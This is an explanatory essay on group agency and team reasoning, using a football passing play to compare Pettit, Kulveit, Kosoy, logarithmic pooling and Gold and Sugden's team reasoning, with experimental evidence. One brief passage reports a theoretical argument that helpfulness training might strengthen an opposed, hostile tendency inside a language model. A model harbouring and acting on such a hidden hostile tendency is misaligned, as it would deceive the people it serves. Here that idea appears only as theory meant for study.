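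On this kind of view, when a group acts, many agents contribute to one event, and the group is not a further agent. "The team scored" is true because the passer threw, the receiver caught the ball and the others did their parts. Similarly, "The company has opposed the merger for thirty years" is about what successive directors have done as directors.

A deflationist can also explain the case of the three judges. They have agreed to let their votes on the premises decide the case, and judge A accepts the verdict in her role as a judge, although she privately disagrees with it. A lawyer can likewise argue for a conclusion she doesn't believe, and we don't conclude that there must be a second lawyer who believes it. The members' votes on the premises still settle the verdict, so Pettit needs more than a difference between the verdict and the members' opinions about liability. Pettit and the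 deflationist disagree about whether a stable pattern of reasoning at the group level is enough for the group to have a mind, or whether organised people are enough to explain the pattern.

If the deflationary view is right, calling the receiver a subagent of the team is misleading, because the team is not itself an agent. He is one of several agents who act together. The comparison of power would still hold, though, because the rows of the team's table are just the things its players can jointly do.

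### Treating a group as an agent

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit wants a theory of agents that consist of other agents, such as corporations with departments or states with citizens. He admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes something a real superagent, and uses the more practical test of whether it makes sense to model the group as an agent.

Kulveit relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting behavior. We take the *physical stance* when we predict a ball's flight from the laws of motion, the *design stance* when we predict that a throwing machine will do what its makers built it to do, and the *intentional stance* when we predict what a passer will do from his beliefs and desires. Kulveit is interested in systems where the intentional stance is useful on at least two levels.

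A football team often passes this test. A rival coach may predict the next play by assuming that the team wants to run down the clock, without knowing what any player is thinking. He may also predict that the receiver will avoid heavy contact because he wants to protect an injured shoulder. Each assumption helps the coach predict something that the other doesn't. By contrast, we can usually predict a crowd in a shopping centre better by thinking about individual shoppers.

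This test doesn't require voting procedures, so it can include a passer and a receiver who merely understand each other well. But usefulness depends on who is making the prediction. A coach who knows every player's instructions may gain nothing by attributing a goal to the team, while a spectator gains a lot. Ludwig could also accept that talking this way is useful and still deny that the team has a mind.

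Kulveit sets three requirements for a mathematical theory of such systems:

- The objects at different levels are of the same type. A theory in which agents vote and produce a "contract" fails, because a contract is not an agent.
- The theory can describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases in which a superagent gains agency at its subagents' expense.
- The objects represent intentionality in some way, such as through goals and beliefs.

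Cartesian frames meet the first requirement, since a player, a team and a league all have frames, and the tensor of two frames is another frame. Kulveit considers Garrabrant's theory a good attempt but finds frames better suited to representing actions than beliefs or goals. For example, the bribed receiver's table stays the same when he starts trying to lose.

Kulveit's second requirement is also only partly met. When a coach forbids throws to the right, we can compare the tables to see what the passer has lost, but not whether the passer minds. Kulveit would eventually like to be able to express the idea that a superagent is *kind* to its subagents. He applies this idea to the human mind, where some people suppress many of their motives in a kind of internal dictatorship, while others try to get their different desires to cooperate.

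### Two coin-flippers

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has suggested a toy model that adds beliefs and goals to something close to a Cartesian frame. An agent chooses a decision d from a set D, and the rest of the world is in some state from a set W. A rule G gives the probability of each outcome for every decision and state. We may attribute a belief and a utility function to the agent if, given both, its actual decision is the *only* one that maximises expected utility. The agent's belief about the state of the world may depend on its decision.

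To apply the model to a group, we treat the members' joint decision as one decision and everyone else's decisions as external. The group has *collective intent* if its joint decision is uniquely best for some belief and some utility function.

Kosoy's example has two players, who can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a fair coin. Suppose both flip. We can make sense of the first player's decision if she wants the results to match but believes that the second player will anticipate any definite choice and do the opposite:

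| first player's decision | what she expects the second player to do | probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| **heads** | choose tails | 0 |
| **tails** | choose heads | 0 |
| **flip** | flip | 1/2 |

Flipping is the first player's single best option, so she has intent. We can explain the second player's decision the same way if we suppose that he wants the results to differ and expects her to match any definite choice he makes.

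Together, however, they have no collective intent. Nothing outside the pair affects the outcome, so there is nothing for the pair to have beliefs about. Let u be any utility function for the pair. If both players flip, the expected utility is

¼u(HH) + ¼u(HT) + ¼u(TH) + ¼u(TT),

where HT, for example, means that the first result is heads and the second is tails. The pair could also have produced any of the four outcomes for certain by choosing heads or tails. An average can't be higher than the highest of the numbers that go into it, so at least one of these definite choices is as good as flipping both coins. Flipping can therefore tie for best but can't be uniquely best.

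If both players choose heads instead, they do have collective intent. If HH has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, their choices yield an expected utility of 1. Replacing one player's choice with a coin flip lowers this to ½, and replacing both lowers it to ¼.

In the passing play, "both left" is uniquely best for a team that wants a touchdown and believes the defender will cover right. But the passer and the defender can also meet the test. In their table, "throw left, cover left" is uniquely best if they want a broken-up pass and believe the receiver will run left. The passer doesn't want this, but the test requires only that we could attribute such a goal to the pair. If the worlds record everybody's choices, *any* set of players who make definite choices will meet the test, because we can give the set a utility function that values exactly those choices.

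The test therefore identifies groups whose joint choice makes no sense as a choice, such as the two coin-flippers, but it doesn't identify teams. It might do better over many plays, because the passer and the defender together will break up a pass on one play and allow a touchdown on the next, and a simple goal that explains both may be hard to find. Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic and thinks a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

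### Members who gain from combining

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) start from the members' goals and ask whether each member gains by joining. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The distribution describes both what the agent predicts and what it wants, because the agent tries to bring about what it predicts. This idea comes from active inference, a theory rooted in neuroscience. The value of an outcome o to member i is log Pᵢ(o), the logarithm of the probability that the member gives it.

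The members form a composite agent by *logarithmic pooling*. The composite's distribution is

P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where the weights β add up to 1 and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, we take a weighted geometric average of the members' probabilities and rescale it. Member i gains if its expected value is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own:

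Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

Suppose the passer and the receiver both strongly favour a touchdown, but the passer would rather have an incomplete pass than a broken-up one, and the receiver has the opposite preference. With equal weights, they pool as follows:

| | T | I | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **passer** | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **receiver** | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| **pair** | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

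The geometric averages are 0.90 for T and √(0.08 × 0.02) = 0.04 for each of the others. These add up to 0.98, and dividing each by 0.98 gives the bottom row. With natural logarithms, each player's expected value rises from about −0.375 to about −0.360.

For the passer, the pair's distribution moves about 0.018 of probability from an incomplete pass to a touchdown, a gain of about 0.044. It also moves about 0.021 from an incomplete pass to a broken-up one, a loss of about 0.029. He gains overall because the two players' disagreement about the failures lowers the total probability of failure.

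The members can't both gain from pooling if there are only two outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are a touchdown and no touchdown, and that the passer gives a touchdown a probability of 0.9 and the receiver gives it 0.8. These are odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, which pool to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.857. The receiver gains because the pooled probability of a touchdown is higher than his own, but the passer loses because it is lower than his.

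In general, with two outcomes, an agent gains only if the outcome it favours becomes more likely. The pooled probability of a touchdown always lies between the members' probabilities, x₁ and x₂. Suppose x₁ is the smaller. The pooled probability is then higher than x₁, so the first member avoids a loss only if x₁ is at least ½. It is also lower than x₂, so the second member avoids a loss only if x₂ is at most ½. Both conditions can't hold when x₁ is smaller than x₂, so at least one member loses. Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, groups of any size can have distributions that let every member gain.

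The method of pooling also matters. An ordinary average of the two players' distributions is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), which lowers each player's expected value from −0.375 to about −0.417. Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging never lets one member gain without another losing. We can see why from their formula for a member's gain,

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where H measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is a measure of how far P departs from Pᵢ that is never negative. An ordinary average is at least as spread out as its members' distributions are on average. If we take the weighted average of the members' gains, the first two terms therefore come to zero or less, and the third can only reduce the total. Lee and colleagues compare ordinary averaging to choosing a dictator at random, which is bad for members with very different goals.

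Logarithmic pooling meets Kulveit's requirement that the members and the group be objects of the same type, since pooling the members' distributions gives another distribution. We can also pool in stages. If we pool a sales department's employees first and then pool the department with the rest of the corporation, we get the same result as pooling everybody at once, as long as the weights match. However, a department may gain by joining the corporation while one of its employees loses. So benefiting from membership is not transitive, although being a subagent in Garrabrant's sense is.

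The pooling test can exclude the defender. Suppose the passer's distribution over T, I and B is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the defender's is (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). The passer values I and B equally, so he gains only if the probability of a touchdown rises above 0.90. Every pool that gives the defender some weight lowers that probability, so no choice of weights makes the passer better off. The defender can't gain either, for the same reason. Lee and colleagues prove that groups of any size can be incompatible in this way.

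But the test checks for shared goals, not membership. It also excludes a receiver who has taken a bribe to lose, even though he is still on the team. And it would include a spectator whose distribution is the same as the loyal receiver's, even though he contributes nothing to the play. There is also no unique way to divide the composite into members. Lee and colleagues show that we can divide any distribution into as many distinct parts as we like, much as we could divide the team's table into its opponent and an imaginary partner.

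The result also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we merge I and B into "no touchdown", the loyal passer and receiver have the same distribution, (0.90, 0.10), so neither gains or loses by pooling. Lee and colleagues count breaking even as a weak benefit but not a strict one. They also show that splitting an agent into near-copies of itself can't produce a strict gain for every member.

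A more basic limitation is that the distributions contain no actions. A player's gain is what he can expect if outcomes follow the pair's distribution, but in football the defender helps determine the outcome. One number also has to represent both a prediction and a preference, which is awkward for a passer who expects to lose but wants to win.

Lee and colleagues developed their theory for neural networks, where the members would be competing tendencies within a model. They show that if one member gains weight, no member that tends the same way loses any, and the composite stays almost unchanged, then some member that tends the opposite way must also gain weight. For example, if a board gives a cautious director more votes and its decisions stay the same, a bolder director has probably gained votes too. They use this result to explain why training a language model to be helpful might strengthen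 an opposed, hostile tendency. They present it as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have identified such members in any actual model.

The tests give different answers even for simple groups:

| test | passer and receiver, improvising | passer and defender | club with a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rational attitudes of its own** | no | no | yes, if the board keeps its judgements consistent |
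| **useful to treat as one agent** | often | rarely | usually |
| **joint choice uniquely best** | yes, for "both left" | yes, for "throw left, cover left" | yes, for most definite decisions |
| **every member gains by pooling** | yes, with the goals in the example | no, if they want opposite results | depends on the members' goals |

The first test is useful for deciding whom to hold responsible for a broken contract, while the second is more useful to a rival coach. The fourth is better for judging whether a group will stay together, since a member who loses by belonging has a reason to leave.

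### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, one of the three researchers behind the pooling theorems, has also proposed a broader and less formal theory called *coalitional agency*. He suggests thinking of an intelligent agent as a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, and of each subagent as a smaller coalition.

Ngo is dissatisfied with the standard way of combining agents that maximise expected utility. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a group that also maximises expected utility must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose that Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. The group gives all the cake to whoever's utility has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so it never prefers a fair division.

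A critic replied that the group with equal weights is better than it looks. If it is sometimes cheaper to supply Alice and sometimes Bob, the group can give the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, and both can expect more cake overall than under an equal split. Ngo accepted this for ideal bargainers. But he pointed out that Alice and Bob would each have a reason to lie about the costs, and that whoever learned that no more cake was coming would have a reason to break the agreement.

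He therefore prefers procedures that are *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each participant does best by following them honestly. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. Ngo imagines a more complex agent whose subagents make predictions by trading in a market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on what to value.

This raises the problem of the three judges again, because a procedure doesn't obviously have beliefs or goals of its own. Ngo hopes we could treat the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. He describes the theory as vague and tentative, and so far it has no theorem establishing when a coalition meets this standard.

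Critics doubt that every agent is a coalition. If every subagent needs subagents of its own, the division never ends. Some capable agents also have no apparent subagents, such as a chess program that searches possible moves and rates each position by a fixed formula. Ngo replies that the division ends with agents that do very simple tasks, such as picking up a cup. He accepts that a chess program can plan well enough to do without a coalition, but thinks this is unusual. An agent that understands its situation less completely needs parts that can object to a plan, even if they can't explain the problem in the plan's own terms.

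Another objection comes from a critic of Ngo, who argues that we should expect the members of any close coalition to turn into the gears of a larger machine. The Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish, is a colony of small organisms that each have a special job and can't survive alone. From a distance, it acts like a single animal. It shows that a group may become more unified while its members lose their independence, though not that coalitions generally develop this way. If a football team became that well drilled, its players might no longer be agents.

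### A player who only follows calls

Suppose that before every play the coach calls a side, and that the receiver always runs to that side. If he hears the call before he moves, he has four plans:

| receiver's plan | coach calls left | coach calls right |
|---|---|---|
| **follow the call** | runs left | runs right |
| **always run left** | runs left | runs left |
| **always run right** | runs right | runs right |
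| **do the opposite** | runs right | runs left |

An obedient player always chooses the first plan, but the other three stay in his table, so he has as much power in Garrabrant's sense as a rebellious player. If training somehow made him unable to disobey, only one row would remain, leaving him with one option, like a spectator.

Kosoy's test is less helpful here. If the receiver has four plans, following the call is uniquely best if he wants to obey and thinks either call is possible. It may also be uniquely best if he wants to score and believes the coach can see the defender. So we can use the test to establish that a goal can be attributed to him, but not to identify which one. If he has only one plan, he passes automatically, because an agent's only option is always its best one. So we also have to require that he has a real choice.

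By List and Pettit's standard, the obedient receiver is clearly an agent. The call specifies which side he should run to, but not how to get past a defender, when to turn or where to put his hands. He has to watch what is happening and adjust his movements to reach his goal. If the worlds included these details, his table would have many more rows.

This standard also distinguishes between machines that could replace the passer. A machine that launches the ball to the left whenever someone presses a button doesn't represent anything about the play, but one that tracks the receiver and corrects its aim seems to have representations and a goal, so it could count as a simple agent, like the robot. Their tables may not show this difference, so we have to look at how the machines work.

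On Kulveit's test, the answer can change during a play. As long as nothing goes wrong, we can predict where the receiver will run from the coach's call alone, and thinking about what he wants doesn't help. When a defender blocks his route, we can no longer predict his next move from the call, and we do better by assuming that he is trying to get open for a pass.

Ludwig's account gives the strongest reason to count the receiver as an agent. If a team acts only through people who act intentionally in their roles, a receiver who was not an agent would contribute nothing of his own. Suppose the coach could move the receiver's legs by remote control. We would say that the coach ran the route using the receiver's body, and the team would have one fewer player even though that body moved exactly as the coach wanted.

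Football players also differ from the organisms in a man o' war in having lives outside the team. A receiver who follows every call on the field can still leave the club, or play chess in the evening. List and Pettit hold that human beings remain agents in their own right whatever groups they belong to. They add that we should organise groups so that they don't dominate their members, which would make little sense if people stopped being agents when they joined.

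Pettit's own example suggests that obedience and agency can even support each other. If the court votes on the premises, judge A has to accept a verdict she thinks is wrong. She can do this only if she can tell the court's judgement from her own and act on the court's. The receiver does something similar when he thinks the right side is open but runs left because the coach called left. If the play breaks down and he hears no new call, he has to work out for himself what the team should do.

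## Reasoning as an individual and reasoning as part of a team

A receiver who has to improvise can ask himself "What should I do, given what the passer may do?" or "What should we do, and what is my part in it?" He treats the passer as part of the environment when he asks the first question, and the team as the agent when he asks the second. Game theorists normally assume that players ask only the first. A few economists and philosophers, among them Robert Sugden, Michael Bacharach and Natalie Gold, argue that people also ask the second, and that answering it takes a different kind of reasoning, which they call *team reasoning*.

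### A play with an obvious answer

Suppose that the defender is absent. A completed pass on the left is worth 10 to each player, a completed pass on the right is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth nothing. The players choose at the same moment and cannot signal. As with the driver's roads, the worlds are numbers for how good the outcome is:

| passer | receiver runs left | receiver runs right |
|---|---|---|
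| **throw left** | 10 | 0 |
| **throw right** | 0 | 1 |

Game theorists call this kind of game *Hi-Lo*. It seems obvious that both players should go left, but this is hard to derive from the usual assumptions that each player maximises his own expected payoff and that both know this about each other. Let q be the probability the passer assigns to the receiver running left. Throwing left is then worth 10q and throwing right 1 − q, so left is better if q is more than 1/11.

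This threshold is low, but the assumptions don't imply that q exceeds it. The passer and the receiver each have a reason to choose left only if they expect the other to choose left. If each expects the other to choose right, both do best by choosing right. Left-left and right-right are therefore both *Nash equilibria*, outcomes where no player could do better by changing only his own choice.

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) considers several ways to break the tie. In one, the passer knows nothing about the receiver and so should treat left and right as equally likely. Throwing left is then worth 5 and throwing right only 0.5. But the receiver can follow the same argument, so the passer should conclude that the receiver is certain to run left, which contradicts the assumption that the two sides are equally likely.

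Another suggestion is that "both left" stands out because of its high payoff. This may explain what people do, but the passer still needs a reason to do his part in the combination that stands out. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten simply added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They regarded this as a temporary measure, and Harsanyi later abandoned it.

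### Team reasoning step by step

The problem looks different from the team's point of view. With no defender, the team's environment has only one state:

| team | only state |
|---|---|
| **throw left, run left** | 10 |
| **throw left, run right** | 0 |
| **throw right, run left** | 0 |
| **throw right, run right** | 1 |

A single agent choosing from this table would pick the top row. A team reasoner finds the best row and then does his own share of it. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, write this out as an argument, which for the passer goes as follows:

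1. I am a member of the team made up of the passer and the receiver.
2. It is common knowledge in the team that each of us identifies with it.
3. It is common knowledge in the team that each of us wants its payoff to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in the team that "throw left, run left" is the only joint choice that gives the highest payoff.
5. Therefore, I should throw left.

To *identify* with a team is to think of it as a single agent with a single objective. Something is *common knowledge* if it is true, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The receiver can conclude from the same premises that he should run left. Neither player has to estimate q before deciding, because each chooses his action as part of a joint choice rather than as a reply to what he expects the other to do.

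Gold and Sugden consider this argument as valid as ordinary reasoning about means and ends. They treat individual reasoning as a special case of it, in which the team has only one member. But the argument works only if there is a single best joint choice. If both matches were worth 10, the fourth premise would be false, and the players would again have the problem of choosing between two equally good ways to match.

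### The same throw from two standpoints

A player can also choose left without reasoning as a team member. Gold and Sugden compare two stories about Hi-Lo. In one, each player believes the other is equally likely to choose either option, and chooses left because that gives him the higher expected payoff. In the other, each identifies with the team and chooses left as his part of the best joint choice. The players have the same options and make the same choices in both stories, but Gold and Sugden say they have a collective intention only in the second.

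This is Gold and Sugden's answer to a problem in earlier theories of collective intention. Suppose two people meet over something valuable, and by custom one demands all of it and the other backs down. Each does what is best for himself given what he correctly expects of the other, and each intends to do so, but they are not acting together. Gold and Sugden argue that philosophers such as John Searle and Michael Bratman had trouble excluding such cases because they looked for the difference between collective and individual intentions in the intentions themselves. Gold and Sugden locate the difference in how each person reached his intention.

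So we can't tell from the passer's table whether he is reasoning for himself or for the team, and we may not be able to tell from his throw either. For a similar reason, the table alone doesn't settle what he ought to do. In their lecture slides *Individual and Collective Agency*, Pacuit and Roy (2010) use a game like this one to ask what it means for the players to be rational. They answer that the question is underspecified until we describe the context, including what the players know.

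### An unreliable team

The argument for throwing left assumes that both players are sure to reason as team members. Bacharach also considered teams where this is uncertain. Suppose each player takes the team's point of view with probability ω, independently of the other, and otherwise follows a known default. Here the default is to go right, perhaps because both players did that at their previous club.

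The team now needs a plan for whichever of its members turn out to be team reasoners. There are two serious candidates, "team reasoners go left" and "team reasoners go right":

| team reasoners on this play | probability | value of the left plan | value of the right plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **both players** | ω² | 10 | 1 |
| **one player** | 2ω(1 − ω) | 0 | 1 |
| **neither player** | (1 − ω)² | 1 | 1 |

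The right plan is always worth 1. The left plan has an expected value of 10ω² + (1 − ω)², so it is better when

10ω² + (1 − ω)² > 1,

which simplifies to ω > 2/11, or about 0.18. If ω is 0.5, the left plan is worth 2.75. If ω is 0.1, it is worth only 0.91, and a player who cares about the team should go right. Plans that send the passer one way and the receiver the other are worth 1 − ω, so they are never better than the right plan.

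This calculation gives the plans' values before anyone knows who will be a team reasoner. A passer who already knows that he is one can ignore the cases in which he isn't. For him, the left plan is worth 10ω and the right plan is worth 1, so he prefers the left plan when ω exceeds 1/10. When ω is between 1/10 and 2/11, he therefore prefers the left plan, even though the right plan is better before anyone knows who will be a team reasoner.

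Bacharach called reasoning of this kind *circumspect* team reasoning. In Gold and Sugden's version, only the players who take the team's point of view need to know ω, because someone who never thinks in terms of "we" may have no opinion about how likely others are to do so. Gold and Sugden also describe *restricted* team reasoning, in which the team reasoners know who is not taking part. In Cartesian frame terms, the team reasoners externalize the others' choices and look for the best joint choice among their own.

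### Does a team reasoner need assurance?

Circumspect team reasoning can require a player to make a sacrifice. Suppose that the passer and the receiver can each stay late to practise or go home. The first number in each cell is the passer's payoff and the second is the receiver's:

| | receiver stays | receiver goes home |
|---|---|---|
| **passer stays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **passer goes home** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

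This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player does better by going home, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay than if they both go home. Gold and Sugden report that between 40 and 50 per cent of people typically cooperate when they play such games once, anonymously and for money. Bacharach's explanation is that some players see the game as a problem for "us" and others as a problem for "me".

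If the team's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs, it is 6 when both stay, 5 when one stays and 2 when neither does. A team reasoner should therefore stay even if he is certain the other player will go home, although he will then get nothing. Bacharach accepted this because a team reasoner is trying to do what is best for the team.

Sugden did not accept it. In his version, a player does his part only if he has reason to believe that the others identify with the team and will reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that nations commit to by ratifying, but don't have to act on until enough of them have ratified. The players might get this assurance from a public announcement or from long experience of one another.

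Sugden later required only that a joint practice give each player a higher payoff than he could guarantee himself alone. Gold and Colman point out that going right can then count as a team solution to Hi-Lo. That makes sense for two players with a settled habit of going right, but this version no longer explains why players without such a habit go left.

### Experiments

People have little trouble with Hi-Lo in practice. Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which 56 students played two such games, one with payoffs in the ratio 10 to 1, as in the passing play, and one with payoffs in the ratio 10 to 9. In each game, 54 chose the option with the higher payoff. Team reasoning can explain these choices, which standard game theory can't, but it isn't the only theory that can.

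Its main rival is *level-k* thinking, which has a closely related form called cognitive hierarchy theory. In the simplest version, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. A level-1 passer throws left because this is worth 5 on average against a receiver who chooses at random, and players at higher levels go left because they expect the others to. To test the theories, we need a game in which they make different predictions.

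Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, used a game with this feature. Two people each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If they choose the same number, each wins that amount, and if they choose different numbers, each loses the larger one. The best joint choice is for both to pick 10, but 10 is the worst number to choose against someone who picks at random:

| number chosen | payoff if the partner chooses it too | average payoff if the partner picks at random |
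|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −5.3 |
| **2** | 2 | −5.2 |
| **3** | 3 | −5.2 |
| **10** | 10 | −8.0 |

A team reasoner should therefore choose 10, while a player at level 1 or higher should choose 2 or 3. The 44 subjects, at the University of Amsterdam, each received 15 euros for taking part and could lose some of it. When both partners chose freely, 28 subjects (64 per cent) chose 10 and 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. When a computer picked the partner's number at random, 6 subjects chose 10.

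This is good evidence that most subjects weren't simply replying to an imagined random partner, but about a third of them did not choose 10 either. Subjects also replied poorly to a partner who really was random, most often choosing 1 although 2 offers strictly better odds. Some level-1 players might therefore have chosen 1 by mistake, but counting everyone who chose 1, 2 or 3 with a free partner raises the level-k share only to 16 per cent.

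Subjects might also have chosen 10 because it stands out as the largest number. Bardsley and Ule therefore ran three more games, with about 30 subjects each, in which the best joint choice was 7, 8 or 5 and finding it took some mathematics. In the hardest game, subjects had to solve 9ˣ = 59,049. The difficulty was meant to make subjects doubt their partners and so favour level-k thinking. Across the three games, between 46 and 50 per cent still chose the best joint number, while 7, 4 and 25 per cent chose as level-k theory predicts.

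The same subjects then chose again, knowing that a computer would pick the best joint number for their partner. Of those who found that number, 83 per cent had also chosen it with a human partner. But 35 subjects chose differently in the two conditions, and 26 of them had chosen a lower number with the human. Level-k theory predicts a shift in this direction. Circumspect team reasoning might also predict it, since smaller numbers limit the loss if the partner is not a team reasoner.

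Evidence from other experiments is more mixed. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one strongly supporting team reasoning and the other supporting cognitive hierarchy theory. In one kind of game studied there, two players try to pick the same item from four, three worth 10 and one worth 9. The most common choice is the 9. This makes sense for a team, because players who each pick one of the 10s at random will match only a third of the time, for an average payoff of 3.33. However, Bardsley and Ule point out that level-k thinking gives the same answer if the players treat the three 10s as a single option, "any 10".

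Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with three possible matches. Two had the same structure, so the third was the best choice for the team. Players were more likely to reason about what was best collectively if the third match gave them more equal payoffs than the others, and less likely if each of the others, considered separately, was better for both players than the third. Faillo and colleagues suggest that no single theory can explain coordination.

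In a more recent test, players had an individual reason not to do their part. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, asked pairs of players to claim discs on a board. Each player earned the value of the discs that only they claimed. Claiming a disc never reduces a player's own earnings, whatever the other player does, so a player reasoning individually should claim them all. But if both do so, neither earns anything. Players reasoning as a team would divide all the discs between them as equally as possible. The share of players who claimed everything ranged from 35 to 63 per cent across the 24 games and was above half in only 4 of them. Most of the others claimed what team reasoning predicts. Much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, many players behaved like team reasoners, but a large minority did not.

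### Would different preferences do as well?

An economist might accept all these results and still deny that anyone reasons as a team. Perhaps the players are individuals who care about each other. We can represent this by letting the passer give weight λ to his own payoff, x, and weight 1 − λ to the receiver's payoff, y, so that he maximises

λx + (1 − λ)y.

Giving weight to the other player's payoff makes no difference in Hi-Lo. The two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so their weighted average equals the original payoff, whatever λ is. Similarly, a passer who cares only about the receiver still has to guess where the receiver will run. Gold and Colman conclude that team reasoning requires a change in who the agent is, not only in what the agent wants.

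Their argument is less convincing for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They say that giving equal weight to both players turns the game into Hi-Lo, but it does not with the payoffs they use, which are those in the practice example. The average payoffs are 3 if both players stay, 2.5 if one stays and 1 if neither does. Each player now does best by staying whatever the other does, so caring about the other player is enough to solve this dilemma.

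Weighing each other's interests equally doesn't resolve every dilemma. Suppose each player gets 4 if both stay and 3 if both go home, while a player who stays alone still gets 0 and the other gets 5. The average payoff is then 4 if both stay, 2.5 if only one stays, and 3 if both go home. Players who weigh each other's interests equally should each do what they expect the other to do. They again have a good equilibrium and a worse one, and no individual reason to expect the good one.

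Other theories keep the individual as the agent but change how he forms his expectations. According to social projection theory, people expect others to do as they do, so the passer expects 10 from throwing left and 1 from throwing right. Gold and Colman object that his throw may be a sign of what the receiver will do but doesn't cause it, and most decision theorists think it irrational to treat a sign as a cause.

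According to the theory of *virtual bargaining*, people do what they would agree to do if they could talk. Gold and Colman reply that the players haven't agreed to anything, so neither has rational grounds to expect the other to do his part. A critic could make a similar complaint about team reasoning, because even if it would be good for the players to form a team, they may not have formed one. Gold and Sugden answer this by assuming as a premise that the players already identify with the team and know this about each other. It is therefore important to explain how people come to identify with a team.

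### What makes someone take the team's view?

Bacharach thought that identifying with a team is a matter of *framing*, meaning the concepts a person uses to think about a situation. A person may see a mark on paper as a circle or as a letter, usually without reasoning her way to either. In the same way, a player may see a problem for "us" or a problem for "me". Bacharach suggested that a game encourages players to see a problem for "us" if it has an equilibrium that they could improve on together, as "both left" improves on "both right".

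For Sugden, by contrast, a player can choose to endorse team reasoning, but rationality doesn't require it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gives more weight to public commitment. On her view, people form a group by openly expressing their readiness to act together, which gives them obligations to each other. This view fits football well, because players sign for a club and agree on a play before it starts. It doesn't fit well when two strangers start pushing a stalled car without speaking.

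The philosopher Susan Hurley thought a theory of rational choice should tell us which of the possible agents, such as the passer or the team, ought to act. Gold and Colman doubt that reasoning about means and ends can do this, because such reasoning has to start from somebody's goals, as it does with a person's successive selves. They think a requirement to identify with a group is more likely to come from morality.

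Another objection is that team reasoning is redundant, because the passer must believe that the receiver will run left, and he can then choose to throw left by ordinary best-reply reasoning. But the passer needs a reason for that belief. He knows that the receiver identifies with the team, and he can infer from this that the receiver will run left only by working out what a team reasoner would do. An individual reasoner could then copy the answer, but somebody has to reason as a team member to produce it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even copying fails, because an individual reasoner who expects the other player to stay will go home.

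### Can a team want what its members do not?

The remaining objection is a dilemma about whether the team's preferences are *autonomous*, that is, independent of what the members want as individuals. Sugden holds that they can be. In his example, every member of a group prefers wine bars to pubs, but the group acts on an objective that ranks pubs above wine bars. In football, the passer and the receiver might both prefer a spectacular long pass, while the team aims to run down the clock.

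Critics argue that autonomous preferences would rarely work. A team can behave like an agent with consistent preferences only if its members agree on what it prefers, when each of them is acting for it and which part each plays. If their own wishes don't produce this agreement, it is hard to see what would. But if the team's preferences are just those of its members, there seems to be no further agent, only individuals who are optimistic about each other.

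The first half of the dilemma is a serious problem for strangers, but less so for an organised team, because the players can learn from a coach or a game plan what the team is trying to do and what each of them should contribute. Team reasoning is also possible when the players are unsure who is acting for the team, because they can allow for that uncertainty by reasoning circumspectly.

Hi-Lo provides a reply to the second half. The team and both players rank the outcomes in the same way, so the team's preferences are not autonomous. Yet a passer who asks what *he* should do gets no definite answer, but he gets one if he asks what *they* should do. A team can therefore change how its members reason even when its preferences are the same as theirs.

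This may not be enough to make the team an agent by Pettit's standard. Gold and Sugden accept this and make no claim about what kind of thing a team is. They use "group agent" more broadly than Pettit does. The term can include the two strangers pushing a car, because the strangers can ask what they should do together even if their group lasts only until the engine starts.
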